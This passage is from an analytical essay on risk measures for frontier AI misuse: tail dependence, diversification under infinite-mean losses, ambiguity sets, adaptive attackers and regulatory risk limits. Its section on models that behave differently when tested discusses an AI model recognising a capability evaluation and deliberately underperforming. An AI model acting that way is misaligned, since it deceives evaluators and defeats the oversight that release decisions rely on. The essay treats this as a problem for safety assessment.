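Sharing the classifier makes a year without any catastrophe slightly more likely, but a double catastrophe 25 times as likely. ES rises modestly at 99% but nearly doubles at 99.9%, because the worst 0.1% of years now consists entirely of double catastrophes. A company that measured only the probability of at least one catastrophe might conclude that sharing was an improvement.

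Other common causes besides classifiers include weight theft, after which thieves could remove the safeguards in every domain at once, and the evaluation errors discussed earlier, which would affect every team's estimate. Murray and colleagues recommend representing such causes directly, as a shared variable that influences several steps or attacks. If the analyst suspects dependence but can't identify its cause, they can instead use a copula, a function that describes how losses move together, separately from how large each one tends to be. Murray and colleagues left copulas out of their cyber models for simplicity.

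A low correlation is not much reassurance either. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) considers 1,000 borrowers, each with a 1% chance of default and correlations below 0.1. At the 99.9% level, the worst-case VaR is about 50 times the VaR that an analyst would calculate before seeing a once-in-a-thousand-years event. A shared shock can produce a factor of about that size. If the defaults were independent, the 99.9% quantile would be about 21 defaults. If a shock with a chance just above 0.1% a year made all 1,000 borrowers default, and their other chances of default were lower so that each borrower's total stayed at 1%, the correlation between any two borrowers would be just under 0.1, but the 99.9% quantile would be 1,000.

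Even with centuries of records that don't include the shock, an analyst could hardly tell whether it was possible. Misuse records are much shorter, so a developer will learn more about shared failures by examining how its safeguards work than by estimating correlations.

### When spreading the risk makes it worse

Spreading risk across independent misuse domains can make very large total losses more likely. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) proves that, for Pareto losses with an infinite mean, the average of several independent losses is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given level above the minimum loss. Compare a release that could cause a loss in one domain with a release that could cause half as large a loss in each of two independent domains. For these Pareto losses, the second release is more likely to produce a very large total. Diversification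 normally has the opposite effect. Something goes wrong more often under the second release, but very large totals should be rarer because they would require either an exceptional loss in one domain or large losses in both.

The table shows this for losses with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 0.5.

| Level | Chance that one loss exceeds it | Chance that the average of two exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
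| 10 | 31.6% | 43.6% |
| 100 | 10% | 14.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.41% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.141% |

At high levels, the average of two losses exceeds x mainly when one of them exceeds 2x. There are two chances for this to happen. With an index of 2, doubling the required loss divides each chance by four, so the average is about half as likely as a single loss to exceed x. With an index of 0.5, doubling the required loss divides each chance by only 1.41, so the average is more likely than a single loss to exceed x.

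That argument covers very high levels, but the theorem covers all of them. For an index of exactly 1, one loss exceeds x with probability 1/x, and the average of two exceeds it with probability

1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²)

The extra term is positive for every x above 1. A Pareto loss with an index below 1 is a Pareto loss with an index of 1 raised to a power greater than one. Raising losses to that power and then averaging them gives at least as much as averaging them and then raising the average to that power, so the result also holds for every index below 1.

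Each loss in the table has a 99% VaR of 10,000. The total of two losses has a VaR of 20,000 if they are perfectly dependent and about 40,000 if they are independent. A developer who added the two VaRs and treated independence as a safety margin would underestimate the VaR of the total by about half. ES is infinite for each domain and for the total, so it is still subadditive but gives no useful bound.

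The theorem also covers rare catastrophes, where usually nothing happens but occasionally a trigger causes a Pareto loss. The triggers can be related in any way, as long as they are independent of the sizes of the losses. Suppose one model creates a 2% yearly chance of an attack in one domain, and another creates a 2% yearly chance in each of two domains, with half the damage per attack. If the tail index is 1 or below, the second model is more likely to exceed any given level of harm. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2025) describes later extensions to independent Pareto losses with different distributions, which is closer to the case of a developer comparing pandemics with cyberattacks.

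The effect cannot hold at every level if the losses have a finite mean. If the average of several identically distributed losses were more likely than a single loss to exceed every level, it would have a higher mean, but the two means are equal. Real losses have a maximum, and so a finite mean, but the theorem can still apply to them below some level. If each loss is capped at 8 billion deaths, the cap does not change whether the average of two losses exceeds any level below 4 billion, so the result still holds below 4 billion. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also extends the result to bounded Pareto losses and to some positively dependent ones.

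A developer can't rule out a tail index below 1 for misuse harm, so it should not lower its estimate of total risk because the harm is spread over unrelated domains.

### Capabilities that are dangerous only together

The limit of 160 assumes that the combined loss is the sum of the separate losses. In the earlier case of hackers who shut down hospitals during an epidemic, the combined loss might be 300 units rather than 200. ES at the 99% level would then be 240 if the two catastrophes always coincided. Counting the extra 100 units as a third loss, with an ES of at most 80, raises the limit to 240.

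Mathematicians have fewer tools for working with such totals directly. *The upper copula capacity* (2026) formulates the worst-case VaR for any rule that combines losses, but notes that most existing results are for weighted sums.

A more serious problem arises earlier, when a developer tests capabilities separately. Murray and colleagues point out that a capability can be below the level of concern on its own but above it in combination with another. Subadditivity does not rule this out, because it applies to losses rather than capabilities, and the loss from a model with two capabilities is not the sum of the losses from two models with one each.

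Suppose attackers must complete two steps to harm a power company. They must get into the network and then damage the equipment, which causes a loss of 100 units. One group tries once a year and, without AI, has a 1% chance of completing each step. A model good at intrusion raises the chance of completing the first step to 10%, and a model good at sabotage does the same for the second.

| Help from the model | Chance of getting in | Chance of causing damage | Chance of success | ES at 99% |
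|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 1 |
| Intrusion only | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 10 |
| Sabotage only | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 10 |
| Both | 10% | 10% | 1% | 100 |

If the company's limit is 25, each capability passes alone, and so does the sum of their risks, but a model with both has an ES of 100. ES is still subadditive here because the two separate losses leave out the attacks that succeed only with both kinds of help. Those attacks have a probability of 9% × 9%, or 0.81%, and an ES of 81. Adding them as a third loss gives an upper bound of 10 + 10 + 81 = 101, just above the true value. This bound is valid, but calculating it requires someone to have thought of the combination, which accounts for 81% of the harm in this case.

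The gap widens with the number of steps. If an attack has three steps and AI help makes a step ten times as likely to succeed, help with one step multiplies the risk by ten, while help with all three multiplies it by a thousand. When capabilities offer alternative routes to the same target, the combined risk may be lower than the sum of the separate risks, because an attacker who can already get in by exploiting a software flaw gains less from also being able to trick an employee.

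Testing every combination is impractical, since ten capabilities form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. A model of the attack narrows the search by showing which capabilities help with different steps of the same attack. Those capabilities are worth testing together, ideally by having a red team attempt the whole attack.

The two capabilities may also belong to different companies' models. In the example, the first company to release raises ES from 1 to 10, and the second raises it from 10 to 100. Their models could be equally capable, and each company would report an increase of 9 if it compared its own model with a world without AI.

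## When the probabilities are unknown or react to the decision

The calculations for combined domains started from a probability for each catastrophe, but for misuse those probabilities are mostly guesses. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can list the possible events but can't say how likely each is. Convex risk measures can handle this uncertainty by using many probability models at once. But the developer has to choose the models, and one popular way of choosing them gives infinite risk for heavy-tailed losses. Adding models is not enough to handle other problems, such as attackers who change their plans when they meet a safeguard.

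### Using a set of models

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of 100 balls each. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds an unknown mixture. A player bets on a colour and wins $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. As Fröhlich and Williamson explain, most people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer the first urn. No single probability accounts for this, since someone who is indifferent between the colours in the second urn should give each a 50% chance, as in the first. The preference can be explained by a set of probabilities if the player compares the worst expected win from each urn. If the share of red balls in the second urn could be anything from 30% to 70%, the worst expected win there is $30 for either colour, compared with $50 for the first urn.

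Föllmer and Weber connect such preferences with risk measures. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that people whose preferences meet certain conditions judge each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of models, which corresponds to a coherent risk measure. In 2006, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini weakened one of the conditions and obtained a rule with a penalty for each model, which corresponds to a convex risk measure.

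Both results rely on a condition called uncertainty aversion. Suppose an attacker will release one of two pathogens, and a health service can stock a vaccine against only one of them. The service has no information about the attacker's choice, so it finds the two vaccines equally attractive. If it tosses a coin to choose, it has a 50% chance of holding the right vaccine whichever pathogen the attacker picks. The coin toss replaces an unknown probability with a known one, and an uncertainty-averse person likes it at least as much as either vaccine.

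The condition that Maccheroni and his co-authors weakened concerns preferences between options that both become less likely. Suppose someone prefers release A to release B, and then each release has only a 10% chance of going ahead, with the same fixed outcome if it doesn't. Gilboa and Schmeidler require that person to still prefer A. Under the weaker condition, the preference may depend on the size of the chance, but not on which fixed outcome is used. The earlier measure that gave a critic's model a penalty of 400 deaths behaves this way, because the critic's model determined the risk at full size but had no effect when every loss fell to a tenth.

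None of this obliges a developer to be averse to uncertainty. Fröhlich and Williamson argue only that uncertainty aversion is rationally permissible. A developer who adopts it must also decide which models belong in the set, and the theory does not determine that choice.

The simplest approach is to list the plausible probability models. After the financial crisis, bank regulators added a "stressed" VaR, which banks calculate with data from a period of severe market stress. A developer could likewise ask several critics for complete loss distributions and use them all. Leaving out mixtures of the listed models doesn't change the worst-case expected loss, because a mixture never has a higher expected loss than the worst model in it. The developer can also report the lowest expected loss alongside the highest, to show how much the probabilities matter. In the example with one critic, the range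 ran from 20 to 1,050 deaths. Planners for climate change and natural disasters use a related method, Robust Decision Making, which tests each option against many plausible futures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes its suitability for frontier AI as largely untested.

A list of distributions doesn't account for any worse distribution that isn't on it. To address this, analysts often start with one reference distribution and add every distribution within a chosen distance of it. This set is called a ball, and the chosen distance is its radius. Fröhlich and Williamson call this approach "hallucinated ambiguity" because the analyst starts with one distribution and adds the uncertainty deliberately. Which distributions the ball contains depends on how the analyst measures distance.

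### Why a small ball can have an infinite worst case

Relative entropy, the distance behind the entropic risk measure, is a common choice for defining a ball of alternative models around the reference model. With a radius of 0.01, a coin that is fair under the reference model can have a chance of heads of at most about 57%. But if the reference model is a power law, the worst-case mean over the ball is infinite for any positive radius.

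To see this, take a Pareto loss with a minimum of 1 and a tail index a above 1, so that its mean is finite. Choose a high level x and build a new model Q in which the loss comes from the reference model P with probability 1 − ε, and from the part of P above x with probability ε. In that upper part, every loss is x^a times as likely as it was under P, so its relative entropy from P is the logarithm of x^a, or a ln x. Relative entropy is convex, so for the mixture

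H(Q, P) ≤ ε × a ln x

If the radius is r, the analyst can set ε = r/(a ln x) and Q will stay inside the ball. The average loss in the upper part is x × a/(a − 1), so that part alone adds

ε × x × a/(a − 1) = r × x / ((a − 1) ln x)

to the mean. Since x grows much faster than its logarithm, this has no upper limit. The table uses an index of 2, for which the reference mean is 2, and a radius of 0.01.

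| Level x | Extra probability given to losses above x | Mean under the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.072% | 3.4 |
| 1 million | 0.036% | 726 |
| 1 billion | 0.024% | 483,000 |

Data could hardly rule out the model in the last row, because even a sample of 1,000 losses would have a 79% chance of containing none from the extra part.

An index of 10 or a log-normal reference model gives an infinite result, as with the entropic measure, but an exponential model does not. If the loss is exponential with a mean of 10, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x/10), so the relative entropy of the part above x is x/10. Because this grows in proportion to x, moving probability further out soon stops raising the worst-case mean. With a radius of 0.01, that mean is only about 11.5.

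Capping the loss makes the worst-case mean finite for the power law too, but the cap then determines its value. With an index of 2, a radius of 0.01 and a cap of 8 billion, the worst-case mean is about 2.2 million, compared with 2 under the reference model.

### Other ways to draw the set

The table compares some alternatives for the same Pareto loss, without a cap.

| Models in the set | Worst-case mean | Worst-case ES at 99% |
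|---|---|---|
| The reference model alone | 2 | 20 |
| No event more than twice as likely as in the reference model | 2.8 | 28 |
| Relative entropy of at most 0.01 | infinite | infinite |
| Wasserstein distance of at most 1 | 3 | 120 |
| Every model with a mean of 2 and a minimum of 1 | 2 | 101 |

Wasserstein distance measures how far an analyst must move probability, on average, to turn one model into another. Moving a one-in-a-million probability by a million units gives a distance of 1, the same as raising every loss by 1. The worst-case mean within a given radius of the reference model is therefore the reference mean plus the radius, however heavy the tail. For ES at the 99% level, the worst model changes only the worst 1% of outcomes, raising them by 100 times the radius.

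This is finite but close to circular, because a developer who chooses a radius of 1,000 deaths has simply decided to add 1,000 deaths to the mean and 100,000 to ES. The radius is also hard to defend to an outsider, since no test measures how far a model is from the truth, in deaths.

The last row of the table is a moment constraint, which fixes some averages, such as the mean and standard deviation, and allows every distribution that has them. With both fixed, the highest possible ES at the 99% level is the mean plus about 9.95 standard deviations. The single domain from earlier, with its 0.8% chance of losing 100 units, has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 8.9, so the limit is about 89, not far above the true ES of 80. For misuse, however, the standard deviation may be infinite, as it is for any power law with an index of 2 or less. All the central estimates from past epidemics,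 terrorism and cyber losses fall in that range.

Experts may find it easier to put limits on the chance of exceeding a stated level. If they agree that the yearly chance of more than 10 million deaths is at most 1 in 32,000, and deaths are capped at 8 billion, then those outcomes add at most 250,000 deaths to the yearly mean. This bound is very pessimistic because it assumes that every such event kills everyone, but the calculation is easy to follow.

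The most defensible choice is probably to limit how many times more likely an event can be than in the reference model, as ES does. The worst-case mean is then finite whenever the reference mean is. The developer can also state the assumption in one sentence, for example that its probabilities may be too low by a factor of up to 10, and then repeat the calculation with a factor of 100.

### Uncertainty about one parameter

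An analyst may prefer to keep a single distribution and average over the uncertain parameter, which can make the tail much thicker. Suppose the damage from an attack is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 units. The chance that it exceeds 200 units is then e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion.

The exponential distribution has one parameter, its rate, which is 1 divided by the mean and so equals 0.1 here. Suppose the analyst isn't sure of the rate and describes it with a gamma distribution, a standard choice for positive quantities, with a shape of 2 and a mean of 0.1. The probability density of a rate R is then 400 R e^(−20R). Averaging the chance of exceeding x, which is e^(−Rx), over all rates gives

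P(L > x) = 400/(20 + x)² = (20/(20 + x))²

For x = 200 this is 1/121, or about 0.8%, four million times the original figure. For large x, the formula behaves like a power law with index 2, even though the loss is exponentially distributed at every possible rate.

The thick tail comes from the possibility of a very low rate, which means a very high average loss. There is only a 6% chance that the rate is below 0.02, which puts the average loss above 50, but that 6% accounts for 93% of the chance of a loss above 200. Although the average rate has not changed, the mean loss doubles to 20 and ES at the 99% level rises from 56 to 380. The new distribution also counts as a power law in the last derivation, so the worst case over a relative-entropy ball around it is infinite.

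Under this model, each observed loss raises the tail index by 1, so the tail thins slowly. After ten losses that average 10 units, the chance of a loss exceeding 200 falls to about 8 in a million, which is still thousands of times the chance under a known rate. A developer that has observed no catastrophic losses keeps its initial index, which is the shape parameter of its gamma distribution. If that shape were 1 and the average rate were the same, the mean loss would be infinite.

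Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", published in 2009 in work on climate change, rests on a similar mechanism. In his model, people must estimate the spread of future outcomes from limited data, and their uncertainty about the spread gives the outcomes a fat tail. If people are also strongly averse to very low consumption, society would give up an unlimited amount today for one certain extra unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman recognised that a bound on the harm would make this amount finite, but argued that its size would then depend heavily on the bound.

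William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. He objected that the second condition would commit society to paying almost anything to remove a tiny chance of extinction, and that people do not treat risks such as asteroids that way.

His reply is a strong objection to the infinite willingness to pay, but it doesn't affect the calculation above, which involves no preferences. The number of deaths from misuse also has a maximum, so a developer need not accept an infinite result. Weitzman's argument still implies that a parameter nobody can estimate may determine most of the measured risk.

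If the analyst takes the worst case over a set of rates instead of averaging, the result changes but still depends on which rates are included. Suppose the set contains every rate between 0.02 and 0.2. The worst-case chance of exceeding 200 is then 1.8%, higher than the averaged figure. The worst-case chance of exceeding 2,000 is about 4 in a billion billion, far lower than the averaged model's figure of about 1 in 10,000. The difference at 2,000 comes entirely from rates below 0.02, which the set excludes. An analyst who uses such a set should explain why it stops where it does.

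### Dangers that are missing from the list

If an event has zero probability in the reference model, it also has zero probability in every model within a relative-entropy ball and in every model that only multiplies the reference probabilities. A Wasserstein ball can include models that give the event a positive probability, as long as the event has a place on the scale of losses. The developer can also add a critic's model to the set, such as a version of SaferAI's model with a positive leak, without measuring its distance from any other model. Either approach can correct a mistaken zero, provided that someone notices it.

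A wider set does not help with an event nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues argue that frontier AI presents a harder problem than Knight's, because analysts cannot even list the events. They contrast this with drug regulation, where a regulator may not know how likely a new drug is to damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and what it costs. Medicine needed over a century to develop the vocabulary and reporting systems that make such harms countable. No one has an equivalent description of an attack with a weapon AI helped to design.

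Records of past incidents cover only part of the list. According to Ziosi and colleagues, many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which favour events that attract attention over the most probable or severe ones. The model may also find routes that its testers have not imagined and so can't check for. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of a language model that has also learned from genetic data and identifies a biological threat that people have missed.

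A developer can avoid part of the problem by listing outcomes by size instead of by route. Every possible year has some number of deaths between zero and the world's population, so this list is complete. If the analyst fails to imagine a route, the result is an underestimated probability, which a wider set of probabilities can represent. But safeguards block particular routes, so the analyst can't use this list to calculate how much a safeguard reduces the risk, or to build up a probability from the steps of an attack. It therefore makes sense to keep both lists and to compare the chance of a million deaths from all the known routes with the chance that experts give when asked about the total. If the second is much higher, the experts think that routes missing from the list account for much of the risk.

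### Attackers who respond to safeguards

Security agencies in the United States have long ranked potential terrorist targets by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence, a formula much like SaferAI's. Louis Anthony Cox criticised this formula in 2008, partly because it does not account for correlation between the factors. Attackers choose their targets with the defences in mind, so the threat to a target depends on how vulnerable it is, and protecting one target may raise the threat to another.

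In the same year, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment, in which experts assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices. The committee objected that terrorists are intelligent adversaries who observe the country's defences and pursue their own goals. It recommended models that explicitly represent terrorists' decisions, and advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults.

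Treating a probability as fixed can lead a developer to choose the wrong safeguard. In this example, one group makes one attempt a year, and a success causes a loss of 100 units. Route A succeeds 0.8% of the time and route B 0.6%. So far the group has always used A. The developer has the resources to block either 90% of attempts on A or half the attempts on each route.

| Safeguard | Chance by route A | Chance by route B | ES at 99% if the group stays with A | ES at 99% if it takes the better route |
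|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.6% | 80 | 80 |
| Block 90% on A | 0.08% | 0.6% | 8 | 60 |
| Block half on each | 0.4% | 0.3% | 40 | 40 |

If the group never changes its method, the developer should put all its safeguard effort into route A. If the group adapts, that choice leaves an ES of 60, and dividing the effort is better. In that case, an analyst who relied on data from last year's attacks would choose the wrong safeguard and report an ES of 8.

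A wider set of probability models helps a great deal here, but it should contain one model for each route the attacker could choose. A set built around last year's frequencies fails because nobody used route B last year, so every model that rescales those frequencies still gives it zero probability. The analyst should also recalculate the loss on every route for each safeguard under consideration. The worst case over the set is then the result against an attacker who sees the safeguards and picks the most damaging response.

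Real attackers often don't take the best route available. They may not know which route is best, or may prefer a familiar one, so a developer who always assumes the best response will overrate some dangers. A penalty can represent the difficulty of switching routes. To estimate that difficulty, the developer needs evidence about how quickly people it has blocked try something else, which it can partly observe in its own traffic. But even an accurate penalty covers only the routes on the list, so the problem of missing states returns when an attacker responds to a safeguard by inventing a new route.

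Adaptation also affects how to interpret a successful test. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can in principle assess misuse risk if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not the intelligence services of a large state. Evaluators have an advantage when they can use versions of the model without safety training, or train it further for a dangerous task, but they lose this advantage if someone steals the weights. The set of probability models for a release decision should therefore include one in which the attacker has everything the red team had, unless the developer can show that its security would prevent theft.

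### Capability that the tests did not find

A successful test shows that a model can do at least that much, but a failed one is much weaker evidence because a different approach might have worked. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Researchers on another project, Naptime, then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning better tools and a better procedure for using them. It exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

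An increase from 5% to 71% is a factor of about 14, well inside the hundredfold range that ES allows at the 99% level. But increases over several steps multiply. If the same new tools raised the chance of success from 5% to 71% at each of three steps, the whole attack would become almost 2,900 times as likely to succeed, which is more than the range allows. A developer who allows for error in each step separately and assumes that the errors are independent will miss this case.

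Ziosi and colleagues list several reasons why tests may understate what users can later achieve with a model. Evaluators may give the model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools, and small changes in prompts can alter the results. These problems cause errors in the estimated probabilities, which a wider set of probability models can represent, but the upper end of that set is hard to choose. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no current method can show that testers have brought out a model's full abilities, so the tests cannot supply an upper limit.

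One solution is to include a risk model that assumes AI help makes every step it could affect succeed. SaferAI's hypothetical system that solves every task in its benchmarks is a milder version. If a release is acceptable even under the stronger assumption, because access is narrow or some later step remains hard without a laboratory, the developer doesn't need to know how capable the AI system is. If the release is acceptable only when the measured capability is correct, the decision depends on the quality of the testing, and the developer should say so.

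### Capability that changes after the test

The model people use may also be more capable than the one the evaluators saw. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before deployment for its ability to help with AI research, not for misuse. The summary came out on 9 November, but the observations in it date from 23 September and concern a snapshot that METR's later assessment calls "Model 3 Early". An evaluator in this position can vouch for the snapshot, but whether the result applies to later versions depends on what the developer changed afterwards.

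Even when the weights stay the same, users can use more computing power on each task than the testers did. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that stop improving at roughly the amount of computing power used per task in training from models that keep improving beyond it, an ability he calls compute extrapolation. A model trained with at most 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per problem might gain nothing from a million, as seems to have been true of early reasoning models, or it might keep improving up to a billion. Tillman thinks AI companies began to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields, and he expects it to make testing for dangerous capabilities much harder.

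The chance of a successful attack therefore depends on the attacker's budget. Suppose an AI model completes a dangerous task 30% of the time with $1,000 of computing, and its success rate rises by 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. An evaluator who spends $1,000 would report 30%, but an attacker who spends $1 million would succeed 60% of the time. By testing at several budgets, the developer can estimate the curve and add a separate probability model to the set for each kind of attacker. Widening the set this way helps as long as the curve continues smoothly. Tillman says the point where extra computing stops helping may be very high or may not exist, and tests at small budgets can't locate it.

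The rest of the field also changes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models. The tasks mostly involve software, so the figures provide little direct evidence about biology. But at that pace, the horizon roughly triples in the six months that can pass between Anthropic's Risk Reports. An attacker may combine an older model with newer ones from other companies, so the harm a release can contribute to may grow even though its own capability has not changed.

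No set of models chosen on the day of release can anticipate all of this. A developer can include models in which growth continues at the recent rate and at twice that rate over the period covered by the loss. It can also state the tools and budgets that its estimate assumes, and recalculate when they are out of date. Recalculating helps if the developer serves the AI model from its own computers, because it can still add safeguards or withdraw access. If the weights are published, the original set has to cover everything that people may do with them later.

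### Models that behave differently when tested

Barnett and Thiergart also consider a model that recognises a dangerous-capability test and deliberately does badly. They argue that this is possible but do not measure how often it happens. If it happens at all, running more tests of the same kind provides no protection.

Suppose that before testing, the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a dangerous capability and will show it, a 1% chance that it has the capability and will hide it, and a 79% chance that it lacks it. The model then fails every dangerous task in a very long series of tests. This rules out the first possibility. The chance that the model is hiding the capability rises from 1% to 1 in 80, or 1.25%, and more of these tests would not change it.

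The developer can put a range on the prior chance that the model is hiding a capability, say from 0.1% to 10%, and take the worst case. If the chance that the model has the capability and would show it stays at 20%, the range after a clean result is 0.125% to 12.5%. The range represents the disagreement correctly, but the evidence doesn't narrow it, and the measured risk depends almost entirely on the upper end that the developer chose. The same arithmetic applies when testers lack the skill to bring out a capability, since they would also get a clean result whether or not the model had it.

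Only a different kind of evidence can narrow the range. Barnett and Thiergart discuss training the model on examples of the dangerous task, which could force it to perform as well as it can. They expect this might work for known types of software flaw, where people can supply the examples. There are no examples to train on for an attack that no one has discovered yet.

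## Setting a limit and using the number in a release decision

The theory of risk measures doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so developers have to get their limit from elsewhere. If expected shortfall (ES) is 5,700 deaths, a developer with a limit of 100 deaths and one with a limit of a million will reach opposite decisions, even if they use the same measure and it satisfies every axiom. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed how other industries set their limits. Some regulators looked at risks that people already accept, such as driving, and a few weighed costs against benefits, but most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries.

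### Limits in aviation, nuclear power and banking

In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a chance of at most one in a billion per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure from a target of less than one accident per 10 million hours, assuming that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Each condition gets a hundredth of the total, so a limit for one failure makes sense only alongside a count of all the failures. US rules for rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards, and now allow 100 in a million for the three together.

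The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US aviation regulator's guidance on system safety, treats such numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement. Designers must also assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely, and ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. A developer who followed this rule would assume that its classifier fails and check which other safeguards could stop an attacker from causing a mass-casualty event. But the guidance excludes sabotage from the external events that designers must consider, and the one-in-a-billion limit was not designed for deliberate attacks such as misuse.

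The UK's nuclear regulator uses two limits for a member of the public's yearly risk of death. The risk is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries with two limits, a company whose risk falls between them must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

Many regulators also use 1 in a million per year as the limit for any one person's risk of death. This works for a factory with a few thousand neighbours, but a frontier model could put everyone at risk. For 8 billion people, it would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year, so a release with a 0.8% yearly chance of killing a million people would meet the limit.

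Limits on large accidents fit misuse better, but they vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances that treats a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 100,000 times stricter. The estimates for novel biological weapons that Mowshowitz cites, converted to a yearly chance, run from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500. By the British standard, the lowest estimate falls between the acceptable and unacceptable levels and the highest is 20 times the unacceptable level, although the harm would be far greater than 1,000 deaths. A developer could reply that AI brings larger benefits than transporting dangerous substances does, but it would then have to say how much larger.

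Maritime regulators have tried such a comparison. They calculated aviation's benefit for each death it risks, measuring benefit by company revenue, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as scientific advances.

Banks previously used value at risk (VaR) at 99% over ten days. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* now requires expected shortfall (ES) at 97.5%, calibrated to a period of market stress. According to AnalystPrep's study notes, *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB)*, one reason for the change was that VaR gave banks no incentive to monitor tail risk. For normally distributed losses, the change makes almost no difference, because VaR at 99% is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and ES at 97.5% is 2.34. For a Pareto loss with a minimum of 1 and a tail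 index of 1.1, the change raises the measured risk from 66 to about 315.

Basel doesn't give a developer a limit to copy, because a bank that doubles its risk can hold more capital. Its rules for handling ignorance are more useful:

- **Default probabilities.** A bank may not put the yearly chance that a borrower defaults below 0.03%, however safe the borrower looks.
- **Dependence.** The requirement for most market risks is halfway between the ES of the whole portfolio and the sum of the separate ES values for each class of risk. For the two independent misuse domains in the earlier example, this would give about 130, between 100.6 and 160.
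- **Missing data.** If a bank can't produce an acceptable stress scenario for a risk that it cannot model, it must use the maximum possible loss.
- **Validation.** For defaults, Basel still uses VaR, at 99.9% over one year, and concedes that robust direct backtesting "will not be possible" at that level. Banks must rely more on stress tests and sensitivity analyses, which must go beyond events that have already happened.

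### What AI law provides

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The law doesn't attach a probability to "foreseeable and material".

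The definition determines which events a developer must consider, but it would make a poor limit. It treats 51 casualties and 50 million casualties alike, just as VaR treats all losses beyond its quantile alike. It also leaves out harm spread over many incidents. A thousand ransomware attacks that each did $10 million of damage would cost $10 billion in total, but no single attack would meet the definition.

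Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies define measurable tiers of systemic risk and explain how they will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They define the tiers by capability and may add risk estimates. They must leave a safety margin for assessment errors and for safeguards that work less well than expected. The Code requires a limit but lets each company choose it, so two companies could comply while tolerating very different amounts of risk.

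### Limit lines

A regulator who cares about both the size and the chance of a disaster can set a separate limit for every size. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the usual formula:

yearly chance of n or more deaths ≤ C/n^α

On a graph with logarithmic scales, this limit is a straight line. C sets its height and α sets its slope. With α = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times less likely. With α = 2, which regulators call risk averse, it must be a hundred times less likely. An activity passes if its curve never rises above the line. The line amounts to a VaR limit for every death toll, and it has some of VaR's faults.

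Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that criterion FN-lines lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. Evans and Høj (2023) illustrate the inconsistency in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* with two systems judged against the line 1/n. One has 0.1 accidents a year that each kill 10 people, and the other has 0.01 accidents a year that each kill 100. Each system's score is its highest ratio of frequency to limit. Both score exactly 1, so both are just tolerable.

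If a regulator judges the two systems together, the limit should double to 2/n, and the combination should be just tolerable, as each system is alone. But the combined systems have accidents that kill 10 or more people 0.11 times a year, against a limit of 0.2, so the score is only 0.55. If both systems had 50% more accidents, each would fail alone with a score of 1.5, but together they would pass with a score of 0.825. A developer under such a rule could get two unacceptable products approved by submitting them as one.

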